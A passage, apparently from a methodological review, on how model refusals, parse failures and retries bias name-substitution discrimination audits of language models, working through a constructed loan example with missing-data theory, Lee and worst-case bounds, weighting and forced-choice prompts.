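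A parser may also reject a clear reply because it doesn't fit the permitted categories. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, asked models to infer the race of 17,998 North Carolina voters from their names. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no usable label for half of them. It refused for 21% of the voters and answered "Unknown" for 29%, and a few replies named a category outside the four that the study scored, mainly Middle Eastern. It answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters. Replies counted as "missing" can therefore combine several behaviours with different causes. These rates do not predict what would happen in a loan audit, because an ambiguous name is a good reason not to guess someone's race.

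### Retries as a hidden filter

Many audits resend a request when the reply is unusable, replacing the model's first reply with a later one chosen only because the software could read it. Repeating the same prompt until an answer arrives, as Bowen and colleagues did, has the same effect on average as discarding the non-answers, but it can remove every sign of them from the published data.

A single retry can hide most of a gap in refusal rates. In the loan example, the model refuses 2% of requests under the name Emily Becker and 6% under Lakisha Washington. If each attempt is an independent draw, the chance of two refusals in a row is 0.02² = 0.04% for the first name and 0.06² = 0.36% for the second, so the gap shrinks from four percentage points to about a third of a point. A lender whose software used the first reply would still encounter the four-point gap.

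The 0.4% failure rate in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit counts only requests that still failed after a retry. The first-attempt rate was probably much closer to 0.4% than to the roughly 6% that independent attempts would imply, because they set the temperature to zero, where a model tends to give the same answer to the same request. Pipal and colleagues, for instance, got identical labels from Haiku when they repeated 200 requests at temperature zero. Retrying an unchanged request at that setting therefore fixes few failures other than technical faults.

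Auditors can instead change the prompt on the second attempt, for example by adding "You must answer yes or no." This recovers more answers, but the recovered answers come from a different prompt, and the group with more failures has more of them. Out of 100 requests under each name, the model in the loan example first approves Becker 62 times and Washington 54 times. If the firmer prompt turns every refusal into a "yes", the totals become 64 and 60, and the gap shrinks from 8 points to 4. If it turns every refusal into a "no", the gap stays at 8.

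Pressing a model to answer can also make its answers worse. Pipal and colleagues tested four versions of their instruction, and every version that reduced refusals reduced accuracy on the names the model did label. An audit of loan decisions has no correct answer to check against, so a similar decline would be hard to detect.

### Few audits publish failure rates by group

An auditor could reveal most of these problems by publishing the share of unusable first replies for each group, but few audits from 2025 and 2026 include this figure. More often they report a rate for the whole study or for each model, and an overall rate can hide where failures are concentrated. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), only 15 of 61,459 replies could not be parsed, but all 15 came from one small model on one secondary task, where they made up 5.1% of the replies.

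Other studies break failures down by model, topic or language instead of by group. *Mind the Language Gap* (2025) reports rates for all three, with the fewest failures in English and the most in Luxembourgish and Spanish. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports response rates for 19 models that labelled texts carrying different names. Most answered nearly every request, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable answer only 70% of the time. The paper attributes this to trouble with the required format rather than to refusals. That may be right, but the response rate alone cannot confirm it because the software recorded refusals, hedged replies and formatting errors under a single code. A separate experiment with dialects had an overall response rate of 95% and found no sign that any model refused one dialect more than another.

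*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports invalid-response rates by demographic group, but the models it tests answer survey questions as if they belonged to those groups. More than 10% of every model's responses to questions with numeric answers were invalid, so asking for a number does not guarantee a low failure rate.

The clearest figures for names come from Lo's main experiment. For GPT-5.6 Luna, which received 1,350 requests in each condition, the failure rates were:

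| What the renter's message contained | Parse failures |
|---|---|
| No name | 4.74% |
| White-sounding name | 3.26% |
| Black-sounding name | 2.37% |
| No name, but a mention of a housing voucher | 3.11% |

A chi-square test across the four conditions gives p = 0.007, and Lo concludes that failures were not independent of the identity cue. Most of the difference comes from the messages with no name. The two name conditions had about 44 and 32 failures, and comparing them directly gives p = 0.16, even if we treat repeated requests about the same renter as independent, so the data are compatible with no difference in failure rates between White-sounding and Black-sounding names.

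Lo also reports a refusal rate of exactly zero in every condition, but calculates it only from replies that parsed. A reply of "I can't help with this" instead of the required JSON would have counted as a parse failure, so some of the parse failures in the table may be refusals.

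## Why dropping non-answers distorts the comparison

An auditor who detects every refusal must still decide how to handle them. A common choice is to drop them and report the complete-case contrast, which is the difference between groups computed only from usable answers. If the model mostly refuses weak applications from one group, that group's remaining applications are stronger on average than the full set the auditor sent, so the group appears to do better than it does.

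### A penalty that looks like an advantage

In a constructed example with invented numbers, an auditor sends a model 200 loan profiles under names associated with group A, and the same 200 under names associated with group B. Half of the profiles are easy, with finances that usually support a loan. The other half are contested, with finances that leave more room for doubt. The model answers every request for group A. For group B, it refuses to answer for 60 of the contested profiles, and these refusals are unrelated to the verdicts it would otherwise have given.

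| Profiles | A: approved | B: would approve if it answered everything | B: refused | B: approved among usable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 80 | 75 | 0 | 75 of 100 |
| 100 contested | 30 | 20 | 60 | 8 of 40 |
| All 200 | 110 (55%) | 95 (47.5%) | 60 | 83 of 140 (59.3%) |

If the model never refused, its approval rate would be 7.5 points lower for group B than for group A. In the complete-case comparison, which drops refusals, the rate is instead 4.3 points higher for group B, even though the model treats group B worse on both types of profile.

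Comparing the groups within each profile type and then averaging the differences removes the error. Among usable replies, group B's approval rate is 5 points lower on easy profiles and 10 points lower on contested ones (20% against 30%). Each type makes up half of the profiles, so the average difference is −7.5 points. This works only if the auditor has recorded which profiles are contested. The auditor should also classify them before seeing any replies, since labels based on the replies could depend on the name.

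### Why random assignment does not help

In a name-substitution audit, the treatment, meaning what the experimenter varies, is the name. Assigning names at random makes the profiles in each group similar on average, and sending every profile under every name makes them identical. But the groups may no longer match once the auditor drops the refusals, because the name may have affected which requests the model refused.

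Political scientists call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable, meaning a variable that the treatment can affect. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, express the resulting error in an equation. For an audit, it becomes

contrast among usable replies = true contrast + γ × (average u for the group − average u for the reference group).

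Here u is another feature of the profiles that affects the verdict, γ is the size of its effect, and both averages cover only the usable replies. In the constructed example, u is 1 for a contested profile and 0 for an easy one. Contested profiles make up 50% of the usable replies for group A but only 29% for group B, a difference of −0.214. Being contested lowers group B's approval rate by 55 points. The error is therefore −0.214 × −55, or 11.8 points, which changes the result from −7.5 to +4.3.

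An auditor who has recorded u can correct for it, as the averages within profile type did. But features that nobody recorded cause the same error. Montgomery and colleagues show that this error can be of any size and in either direction, and that a larger sample does not reduce it.

They also showed with real data that an estimated effect can change sign. In 2017, they showed about 1,200 people a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. For a randomly chosen group, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible US Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping her in her post by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among people who saw their own politics as close to hers, the addition appeared to raise support by 0.26 points. The mention of Trump had made Eid seem more conservative, so the analysis compared people who felt close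 to her after reading it with a less conservative group who felt close to her without it.

The mistake is common. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, and found that 35 conditioned on a post-treatment variable. About a quarter of the 75 dropped cases or selected subsets using such a variable. Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, found that seven of 20 audits of legislators and nine of 29 audits of employers wrongly restricted an analysis to people who had replied.

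Epidemiologists and sociologists describe the same problem with causal diagrams. Elwert and Winship (2014), in *Endogenous Selection Bias*, attribute the error to conditioning on a collider, a variable that two other variables both affect. Whether the model answers is a collider if it depends on both the name and the profile. Restricting the analysis to answered requests then creates a link between name and profile that the audit's design had removed. Collider bias may also explain the "obesity paradox", an example in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*. Obesity is associated with higher mortality in the whole population, but often with lower mortality among people who already have a chronic disease.

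Language-model audits avoid a related problem with email audits. Officials usually see the sender's name before deciding whether to open an email, so only some of them read the details in the message. *Audit experiments of racial discrimination and the importance of symmetry* points out that this can bias the comparison. A model receives the name and the profile together, so the name cannot affect whether the model receives the profile.

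### Three kinds of missing answers

In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin set out the conditions under which an analyst can ignore the reasons why data are missing. His paper, *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), is the origin of the standard classification, which now has three categories:

- Answers are missing completely at random when every request has the same chance of going unanswered. A network fault that loses 2% of requests, whatever they contain, has this effect.
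- Answers are missing at random when the chance depends only on things the auditor has recorded, such as the profile and the name. In the constructed example, the model refuses 60% of group B's contested profiles, but within that category the refusals are unrelated to the verdicts.
- Answers are missing not at random when the chance also depends on what the answer would have been. For instance, safety training might make a model refuse to decide in cases where it would otherwise have rejected a Black applicant.

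*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) illustrates the categories with a school survey of obesity. If some students accidentally lose their questionnaires, the data are missing completely at random. If teenagers of a certain age refuse to report their weight out of rebelliousness, the data are missing at random, because the school knows everyone's age. If obese students hide their weight out of embarrassment, the data are missing not at random.

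Authors use "missing completely at random" in different ways. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that Rubin never mentions the term in his paper and instead uses a related condition, "observed at random". Some later authors apply "missing completely at random" even when the chance of a missing outcome depends on recorded characteristics, as long as it does not depend on the outcomes themselves. In an audit with one outcome per request, most statisticians would call this missing at random.

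Dropping missing answers can distort a comparison even when they are "missing at random", although the phrase can suggest that dropping them is safe. In the constructed example, the answers are missing at random and the complete-case contrast still has the wrong sign. Under certain conditions, Rubin's result allows an analyst to ignore the process that caused the gaps, but the analysis must still use the recorded information that explains them. A single average over all the usable replies leaves out that information, which averaging within profile type would use. Seaman and colleagues warn that practitioners may mistake Rubin's result for a broad licence to ignore missing data.

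Suppose now that all 60 refusals replace rejections. If the model answered everything, it would approve 20 of group B's contested profiles and reject 80. With the refusals, the auditor sees 20 approvals and 20 rejections, so the approval rate on contested profiles appears to be 50%. The complete-case rate for group B is 95 of 140, or 67.9%. Calculating the rate for each profile type and then averaging lowers it to 62.5%, which is still 15 points too high. The auditor therefore reports a 7.5-point advantage for group B instead of a 7.5-point penalty.

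An auditor can't determine from the replies alone whether the correction has worked. In the original version of the example, the auditor receives 8 approvals, 32 rejections and 60 refusals for group B's contested profiles. If the model would have approved 20% of the refused profiles, group B's overall rate is 47.5%. If it would have rejected them all, the rate is 41.5%. The auditor's records are the same in both cases. For this reason, Mohan and Pearl describe Rubin's version of missing at random as untestable.

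Knapp (2019) argues in *Almost All Missing Data Are MNAR* that nearly all missing data are missing not at random. This is plausible for audits because the details of a file that make a model less likely to approve a loan could also make it less likely to answer. But an auditor has every word the model received, which is much more than a survey researcher knows about a respondent. At temperature zero, those words almost completely determine the reply, so whether an answer is missing depends almost entirely on what the auditor has recorded.

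This advantage is hard to use. If the model always refuses a particular profile under a particular name, there is no answered request with the same profile and name to replace it. Mohan and Pearl explain that recovering what the complete data would show generally requires some observed answers for every combination of the recorded variables, because otherwise the missing values could be anything. Grouping profiles into broad types such as "contested" supplies those answers. But profiles within a type differ, and if the model refuses the weakest ones, the refusals are again related to the verdicts.

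### When dropping non-answers is harmless

For a yes-or-no outcome, a short formula gives the error from dropping refusals. Let r be the share of a group's requests that the model refuses. Then

error in the group's approval rate = r × (approval rate among answered requests − approval rate the refused requests would have had).

For group B in the original example, this error is 0.30 × (59.3 − 20), or 11.8 points. The error in the group contrast is the group's error minus the reference group's error.

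Dropping refusals does not distort the comparison if, within each group, the model would have approved the refused requests at the same rate as the answered ones. This holds on average when answers are missing completely at random. The errors in the two groups' approval rates could also cancel out, but an auditor has no reason to expect that.

Unequal refusal rates do not always distort the comparison. Suppose the model refuses 40% of group B's requests, 40 easy profiles and 40 contested ones, regardless of the verdict it would have given, and refuses none of group A's. The remaining replies for group B contain 45 approvals on easy profiles and 12 on contested ones. That is 57 of 120, or 47.5%, which is the correct rate.

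Equal refusal rates do not guarantee a correct contrast either. Suppose the model refuses 60 of group A's easy profiles and 60 of group B's contested ones, again regardless of the verdict, so that both refusal rates are 30%. The complete-case rate is then 62 of 140 (44.3%) for group A and 83 of 140 (59.3%) for group B, which turns group B's penalty of 7.5 points into an advantage of 15 points.

Medical researchers face the same problem when patients drop out of clinical trials. Bell, Kenward and colleagues (2013), in *Differential dropout and bias in randomised controlled trials*, used a kidney cancer trial and a simulation to show that an estimate can be biased even when dropout rates are equal, and unbiased when they differ. The bias depends on which patients leave and how the researchers analyse the remaining data.

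If the model refuses the same profiles under both names, the comparison is fair but covers only the profiles it answers. Dropping the same 60 typical contested profiles from both groups gives rates of 65.7% for group A and 59.3% for group B, a contrast of −6.4 points. The penalty shrinks because the remaining set contains fewer contested profiles, on which the model treats group B worst.

The effect of refusals can also depend on the scale used to compare the groups. Suppose the model refuses half of the requests it would otherwise have rejected, in both groups, and none of those it would have approved. On average, the approval rates among answered requests become 71.0% and 64.4%, and the contrast shrinks from −7.5 to −6.6 points. But halving the rejections doubles each group's odds of approval, which adds ln 2 to both log-odds and leaves their difference at −0.30. This holds only if the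 model refuses the same share of rejections in each group, and a refusal mechanism that responds to names would break that condition.

### Small refusal rates and small effects

A low overall refusal rate limits the error, but the error may still be large enough to hide a small effect. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 requests for each group and, with no refusals, the model would approve 500 for group A and 480 for group B, a penalty of 2 percentage points. If the model instead refuses 40 of the group B requests it would have rejected, the overall refusal rate is only 2%, but group B's complete-case approval rate rises to 480 of 960, or 50%, and the penalty disappears. With 60 such refusals, an overall rate of 3%, group B would appear to have an advantage of about 1 percentage point.

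Sending more requests would not help. The confidence interval would become narrower, but its centre would still be wrong.

Vohra and Ravikiran's audit had a failure rate of 0.4%. If a yes-or-no audit had the same rate and all its failures fell in one of two equally large groups, dropping them would change the measured gap between the groups by at most 0.8 percentage points. If the model approved half of the requests it answered and would have rejected all the missing ones, the error would be about 0.4 points. An error of that size hardly affects a gap like the 8.5 points that Bowen and colleagues found with GPT-4 Turbo, but it could account for much of a one-point gap.

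### Does a refusal hide an answer?

The calculations so far assume that the model would have given some verdict on each profile it refused. One could object that the refusal was the model's response, so no verdict is missing.

Coppock makes a similar point about human audits, using an experiment in which election officials received emails asking how to vote. The officials answered 70.5% of emails from people with non-Latino White names and 64.8% from people with Latino names. The experimenters also compared how friendly the replies were. But a reply that was never sent has no friendliness to measure, so the name's effect on friendliness is undefined for an official who would reply to only one of the names.

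The objection is weaker for a language model, because an auditor can often make it answer. Tripathy and Buckmann blocked every token except "approve" and "deny", which always produces a verdict. A firmer instruction often produces one too. A more invasive method, discussed in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, suppresses refusals by changing the model's internal processing. Himelstein and colleagues (2026) used this method because question-and-answer tests of fairness can treat a refusal as a sign that a model is fair.

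However, these methods can give different results. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.03 and "no" with probability 0.02, and refuses the rest of the time. If the auditor blocks refusals, the model says "yes" 60% of the time. If a prompt instead tells it to decide because the lender needs an answer, it might say "no" much more often. The answer a model would have given is therefore well defined only once the auditor specifies how to obtain it. That answer describes how the model behaves under the chosen procedure, not a verdict it had already reached before refusing. It is most relevant if a lender would use the same procedure.

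Many audit questions don't depend on what a model would have said in place of a non-answer. An audit's estimand is the quantity being estimated, and the table gives four possible estimands for the original constructed example.

| Question | What the auditor compares | Needs would-be answers? | Group B minus group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model refuse one group more often? | Refusal rates | No | +30 points |
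| How often does an application lead to an approval? | Approvals as a share of all requests, counting refusals as non-approvals | No | −13.5 points |
| Does the name change the verdict on profiles that the model answers under both names? | Approval rates for those profiles only | No | −6.4 points |
| Would the name change the verdict if the model had to answer every request? | Approval rates for all profiles | Yes | −7.5 points |

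The figure of −6.4 points depends on the assumption that the 40 contested profiles the model answered for group B are typical of all contested profiles. The complete-case contrast of +4.3 points can't be used to answer any of the four questions, because it compares verdicts on one set of profiles for group A with verdicts on a different set for group B.

Coppock's reanalysis of the email experiment shows how much the choice of estimand can matter. When he compared only the replies that officials sent, Latino names appeared to receive 3.5 points fewer friendly replies (95% confidence interval from 7.5 fewer to 0.5 more). When he counted each missing reply as "not friendly", the gap was 6.1 points (from 9.5 fewer to 2.7 fewer). The larger gap partly reflects the lower reply rate, so it doesn't show that the officials who replied were less friendly.

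Coppock also compared the 719 matched pairs in which both officials replied, one to each type of name, and found a gap of 5.6 points (−10.4 to −0.7). To interpret that gap as the effect of the name on officials who would reply to either name, he had to assume that each official who replied would also have replied to the other name. Without that assumption, the bounds on the effect are too wide to be informative.

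An auditor can check directly which profiles a language model answers under both names, because the model can receive the same profile under each name with no memory of the earlier request. At temperature zero, one request per name largely settles this. At higher temperatures, the model may answer a profile on one attempt and refuse it on the next, so the auditor needs repeated requests to estimate how often each happens.

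Counting refusals as non-approvals also has limits. It makes sense for a loan decision if an applicant who gets no verdict gets no loan. But if the lender passes every case the model refuses to decide to a human loan officer, the final decision depends on that officer. Numeric outcomes have no natural substitute for a missing answer. Scoring a refusal as 0 on a 1–5 scale would treat it as worse than the worst rating, and there is no interest rate to record when no loan is offered.

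*Refusal Is Not Scored* recommends that auditors report refusal rates by group alongside the bias they find in completed answers. Refusal rates can be calculated without knowing how the model would have answered the prompts it refused, but the bias in completed answers is a complete-case comparison and has the same weakness as the +4.3 points above. In that study, Llama 3.1 answered only 2 of the 60 North Korean prompts about what action to take, so a comparison of its completed answers would rest on two unusual replies.

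## What can be concluded when answers are missing

When answers are missing, an auditor can either make an assumption about the verdicts the model did not give or ask a question that does not depend on them. In the constructed loan example, the contrast for group B ranges from −13.5 to −6.4 points depending on this choice, and an auditor who makes the weakest assumptions cannot rule out an advantage for group B.

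### Counting a refusal as a denial

Suppose the lender pays out only after the model answers "yes". A refusal then has the same effect as a "no", so group B's approval rate is 83 of 200, or 41.5%, which is 13.5 points below group A's 55%. This difference measures how much less often an application with a group B name leads to a loan. To calculate it, the auditor needs to know what the lender does with a refusal, but not what the model would have answered instead.

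This figure combines the effects of refusals and harsher verdicts. If the refused profiles resemble the contested ones that the model answered, the model would have approved 12 of the 60. Those lost approvals account for 6 of the 13.5 points, and harsher verdicts account for the other 7.5. Stopping the refusals would therefore remove less than half of the gap.

If the lender sends refused applications to a human reviewer, the contrast depends on the share h that the reviewer approves:

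contrast = −13.5 + 30h percentage points.

If a human reviewer approves 20% of the group B applicants the model leaves undecided, the contrast in approval rates is −7.5 points. If the reviewer approves 30%, the model's rate for group A's contested profiles, the contrast is −4.5 points. An audit of the model alone cannot measure the reviewer's approval rate, h, and the applicant's name may also influence the reviewer. Even if h were 45%, which would make the two groups' approval rates equal, 30% of group B's applicants would have to wait for a human decision, while none of group A's would.

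### Worst-case bounds

The auditor may instead want to know whether the name would change the verdict if the model answered every request. Without assumptions about the missing verdicts, the auditor can only calculate a range for the contrast. If the model would have rejected all 60 refused profiles, group B's approval rate is 41.5%. If it would have approved them all, the rate is 143 of 200, or 71.5%. The contrast therefore lies between −13.5 and +16.5 points.

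These are worst-case bounds, which the economists Horowitz and Manski developed into a general method for experiments with missing data. They require only that the outcome has a known minimum and maximum. The distance between them is

width = (refusal rate for group A + refusal rate for group B) × (highest possible outcome − lowest possible outcome).

If a model refuses 30% of prompts about one group and none about the other, the bounds on the difference between the groups' averages are 30 percentage points apart for a yes-or-no verdict scored 0 or 1. On a 1–5 rating scale, the same refusals put the bounds 1.2 rating points apart. An interest rate has no natural maximum, so the bounds are infinitely far apart unless the prompt restricts the model to a fixed list of rates.

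The bounds are useful when few answers are missing. If 0.4% of requests fail in a yes-or-no audit with two equally large groups, the bounds are only 0.8 points apart. When many answers are missing, the bounds can be too wide to support any conclusion. In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, Lee (2009) studied whether the Job Corps, a large US job-training programme, raised hourly wages. Only people with jobs have wages, and more than 40% of the people in the study had no job four years after the experiment began. Lee's worst-case bounds on the effect ran from −0.75 to +0.80 in log wages, so the programme could have halved wages or doubled them.

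An auditor can still judge which values in the range are plausible. The formula for the human reviewer also works here if h stands for the share of refused profiles that the model would have approved. The penalty disappears only when h reaches 45%. Among the contested profiles it answered, the model approved 20% for group B and 30% for group A. To reach 45%, it would have had to approve refused profiles at a much higher rate than similar ones it answered. This seems unlikely, but the data cannot rule it out.

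### Lee bounds

Lee narrowed the range by considering fewer people. The equivalent in an audit is to consider only profiles that the model would answer under either name, since every other profile lacks at least one of the two verdicts.

The method assumes monotonicity, which means that changing a group A name to a group B name can turn some answers into refusals or some refusals into answers, but not both. The model in the example answers every request for group A, so the assumption holds automatically.

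The auditor then works out how many of group A's answers have no counterpart in group B. That share is

p = (answer rate for group A − answer rate for group B) / answer rate for group A.

Here p is (100% − 70%)/100%, or 30%, so 60 of group A's 200 answers concern profiles that the model refuses under group B names. An auditor who knows only the totals cannot identify those 60, but can bound group A's approval rate among the other 140 by trimming, which means removing 60 answers from one end of the outcome scale. Removing 60 approvals leaves 50 approvals among 140 answers (35.7%), and removing 60 rejections leaves 110 (78.6%). Group B's rate among its 140 answers is 59.3%, so the contrast lies between −19.3 and +23.6 points.

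In this example, the Lee bounds are wider than the worst-case bounds because the same 60 uncertain answers affect an average over 140 profiles instead of 200. Lee's method works best when both groups have many missing answers but at similar rates. In the Job Corps data, about 61% of the programme group and 57% of the control group had a recorded wage. Lee therefore trimmed only 6.8% of the programme group's wages and obtained bounds of −0.019 and +0.093, about one-fourteenth as wide as the worst-case bounds. If a model refused 30% of one group's requests and 32% of another's, the worst-case bounds on the approval gap would be 62 points apart and the Lee bounds about 3.

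Recorded features of the profiles can tighten the bounds. In the example, the model refuses no easy profiles, so the contrast there is exactly −5 points. Among contested profiles, trimming 60 of group A's 100 answers leaves an approval rate between 0% and 75%. Group B's rate is 20%, so the contrast lies between −55 and +20 points. Averaged over the 100 easy and 40 contested profiles that the model answers under both names, the bounds become −19.3 and +2.1, so a large advantage for group B is no longer possible. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* uses machine learning to extend this approach to many features at once.

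Monotonicity can fail when a model refuses some profiles under each name. In the earlier variation, the model refuses 60 easy profiles for group A and 60 contested ones for group B. The answer rates are equal, so the auditor trims nothing and both Lee bounds equal the complete-case contrast of +15 points. Yet if the refusals are unrelated to the verdicts, the contrast on profiles answered under both names is −7.5 points. As a partial check, Lee suggests comparing the recorded features of the answered cases in the two groups. Here that comparison would reveal the failure, because easy profiles make up 29% of group A's answers and 71% of group B's.

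Okamoto (2023) notes in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* that it is sometimes unclear whether monotonicity holds, and that researchers often regard the bounds as wide and not very informative even when it does. Zhang and Rubin's version, which Lee describes, does not assume monotonicity, but it gives informative bounds only if the two answer rates add up to more than 100%. In the variation, the rates add up to 140%, and the range still runs from about −49 to +98 points.

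### Profiles answered under both names

Lee calls monotonicity "fundamentally untestable" because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the programme. But a language-model auditor can see which profiles receive an answer under both names. The Lee bounds apply to these same profiles, so the auditor can calculate the contrast between names for them directly, without trimming or assuming monotonicity. In the example, the contrast is −6.4 points.

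The comparison shows only whether the name changes the verdict when the model would give one under either name. It requires that the requests be independent of one another and that the model behave consistently enough for "answered" to be meaningful.

Sampling at a temperature above zero weakens that consistency. If the auditor sends one request per name, a profile enters the comparison only if the model answers under both names, so its chance of entering is the product of its two answer rates. The loan file for Emily Becker and Lakisha Washington would enter 0.98 × 0.94, or 92%, of the time. A profile that the model answers 90% of the time under one name and 50% under the other would enter 45% of the time. The profiles remain matched because each has the same weight in both groups, but those the model answers more often count for more. With repeated requests, the auditor can estimate both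 answer rates, average the verdicts for each profile and weight all profiles equally.

The prompt's format still influences a model's answers when they are repeatable at temperature zero. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a test on social-bias questions that included "unknown" among the possible answers. Moving that option changed whether the model abstained on 7.8% of the questions, although a single fixed order misstated the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points. Two auditors who order the options differently could therefore find almost the same refusal rate and still compare different sets of profiles.

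The comparison also leaves out the applicants whom refusals affect most. In the example, these applicants all have contested profiles, for which group B's penalty is largest. A model that refused all but its safest cases for one group might show no gap in the remaining cases.

### Weighting and multiple imputation

Weighting uses the answered profiles to represent refused ones of the same type. The model answered 40 of group B's 100 contested profiles, so each of those answers counts 2.5 times. The weighted contrast is −7.5 points, the same as the result of averaging within each profile type.

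Multiple imputation fills the gaps with simulated verdicts. For each of the 60 refused profiles, software draws a "yes" with a probability of about 20%, the approval rate among the contested profiles that the model answered, and then calculates the contrast. It repeats the whole procedure m times, usually allowing for uncertainty in the 20% figure as well, and averages the m contrasts. The variance of that average is

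total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × V,

where W is the average sampling variance within the completed datasets and V is the variance of the contrast between them. The second term reflects uncertainty about the simulated verdicts. Filling each gap once with a median, as Salinas and colleagues did, leaves this uncertainty out.

Both methods estimate the contrast that the model would produce if it answered everything. Both assume that answers are missing at random, meaning that within each type of profile, the model would have approved the refused cases at the same rate as the answered ones. Lee rejected the equivalent assumption for wages because people are more likely to take a job when the pay offered is higher.

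If all 60 refusals replaced rejections, both methods would produce the same false 7.5-point advantage for group B as averaging within profile type did. A larger sample or more imputations would not correct it, because both methods estimate the approval rate of the refused profiles from the answered ones, and that estimate would be wrong.

Weighting also becomes unstable when a model answers very few requests from one group. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Llama 3.1 gave two answers to North Korean prompts about actions, so each answer would have to count 30 times.

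### Forcing an answer

An auditor can also try to prevent refusals by insisting on a choice in the prompt or by removing the option to abstain. This can produce a verdict on every profile, but the contrast then describes how the model behaves under pressure to choose. For a fair comparison, the auditor must use the same forcing prompt for every request, including those the model would have answered anyway.

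Researchers who tested models for political opinions adopted this practice early. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 studies that gave models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 propositions, four levels of agreement and no neutral option. Ten of the studies used prompts meant to force a choice. When Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models from 2023 without such a prompt, five gave at most one valid answer. Even the most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions.

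Most of the invalid replies still addressed the proposition. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of them and found that 63% argued for both sides, 22% argued for one side and only 6% refused outright. A forcing prompt therefore mostly replaced qualified, possibly informative answers with a single label.

The wording of the forcing prompt also mattered. Llama 2 models complied when told to answer only with a label, but stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. Both versions of GPT-4 gave almost no valid answers under any forcing prompt. An auditor who discards the remaining non-answers is again making a complete-case comparison.

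Röttger and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for longer pieces of writing, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in the written one, and Mistral did the same on 23. These reversals show that a forced label may not predict what a model will write for a user. They do not isolate the effect of forcing, because the writing prompts also demanded a clear stance.

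In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives in pairs of countries from a list of 11, using two answer scales. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, the model chose the midpoint every time. On a four-point scale without it, the model ranked some countries above others. Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking comes largely from the format, and that researchers should not treat it as evidence of a deep bias. A consistent ranking under forced choice could still matter in a system that has to break ties, but it would not justify claiming that the model values lives unequally when it can express indifference.

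A midpoint answer also differs from a refusal, as *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) notes for political tests. An auditor can score "no preference" as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a refusal has no position on that scale. Adding a midpoint to a loan audit therefore does not measure how often the model would decline to judge.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, tested ten open-weight models with and without a neutral option. Most of their forced-choice questions asked the model to choose between two groups or between a stereotype and its opposite. They report that adding the neutral option rarely changed the measured preference by more than 5 percentage points. Yet in their results for gender, the change exceeded 5 points in 23 of 50 combinations of model and test. The largest change was for Llama 3.1 70B on DiscrimEvalGen, a test in which models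 choose who should receive a benefit. Its gender preference fell from 77.4% to 32.6% when it could decline to answer.

Llama took the neutral option in 91.9% of its replies on that test, so the second figure describes only the few replies in which it chose a group. The model may have chosen differently in those replies than it would have in the rest, or it may have abstained on the questions where its preference was strongest. For the same reason, Marcuzzi and colleagues are right to warn against reading a high abstention rate as evidence of fairness.

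The neutral option mattered less when each question concerned only one person, as in a name-substitution audit. In that format, nine of the ten models skipped fewer than 4% of the DiscrimEvalGen questions. But the models skipped between 16% and 47% of the questions on BBQ, a stereotype test in which the text gives no basis for an answer. Forcing an answer probably distorts the results less when the question is a routine loan decision than when it has no reasonable answer.

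There are practical arguments for forced choice. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends a fixed scale because it allows consistent comparison of millions of replies and because longer answers would take too much computation. Forced choice also matches a lender's system that accepts only "approve" or "deny". If the system allows "refer to a loan officer", the audit should offer that option too. However, a forced choice does not always reflect the model's reasoning. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), 34.2% of 7,959 replies gave an explanation whose stance differed from the selected answer.

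### Reporting refusals beside verdicts

An auditor can report refusals and verdicts separately. *Refusal Is Not Scored* recommends reporting each group's refusal rate before any filtering, alongside the bias among completed answers. Without the refusal rates, a reader cannot know how many requests the bias figure covers. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a test of models that grade other models' answers, follows a similar practice. It lets the grader reply "N/A", leaves those cases out of the scores and reports their share separately. For two of the graders, the scores on one category of test left out close to half the cases.

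Partial refusals need their own category because they can affect a different group from outright refusals. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, most of Llama 3.1's refusals were to North Korean prompts. Gemma 3 and Mistral never refused, but they opened with a disclaimer about being an AI in 10 of 120 answers about Americans and 1 of 120 about North Koreans.

For the constructed example, suppose that 12 of group A's answers and 4 of group B's open with a disclaimer. A two-channel report could then look like this, with the verdicts restricted to profiles that the model answers under both names:

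| | Group A | Group B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, share of all requests | 0% | 30% | +30 points |
| Disclaimed and then answered, share of all requests | 6% | 2% | −4 points |
| Answered without a disclaimer, share of all requests | 94% | 68% | −26 points |
| Approved, share of profiles answered under both names | 65.7% | 59.3% | −6.4 points |

Counting the disclaimers as refusals would reduce the reported refusal gap from 30 points to 26 and remove up to 16 profiles from the verdict comparison. Parse failures should have a separate row because a lender can often fix them by changing the software. They should be counted from the model's first replies rather than from retries.

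## Token probabilities against written answers

Refusals and parse failures seem to matter only when an audit depends on written replies. The log-odds score, which Tamkin and colleagues introduced to audits of decisions about people, uses only the model's token probabilities.

### From one token to a discrimination score

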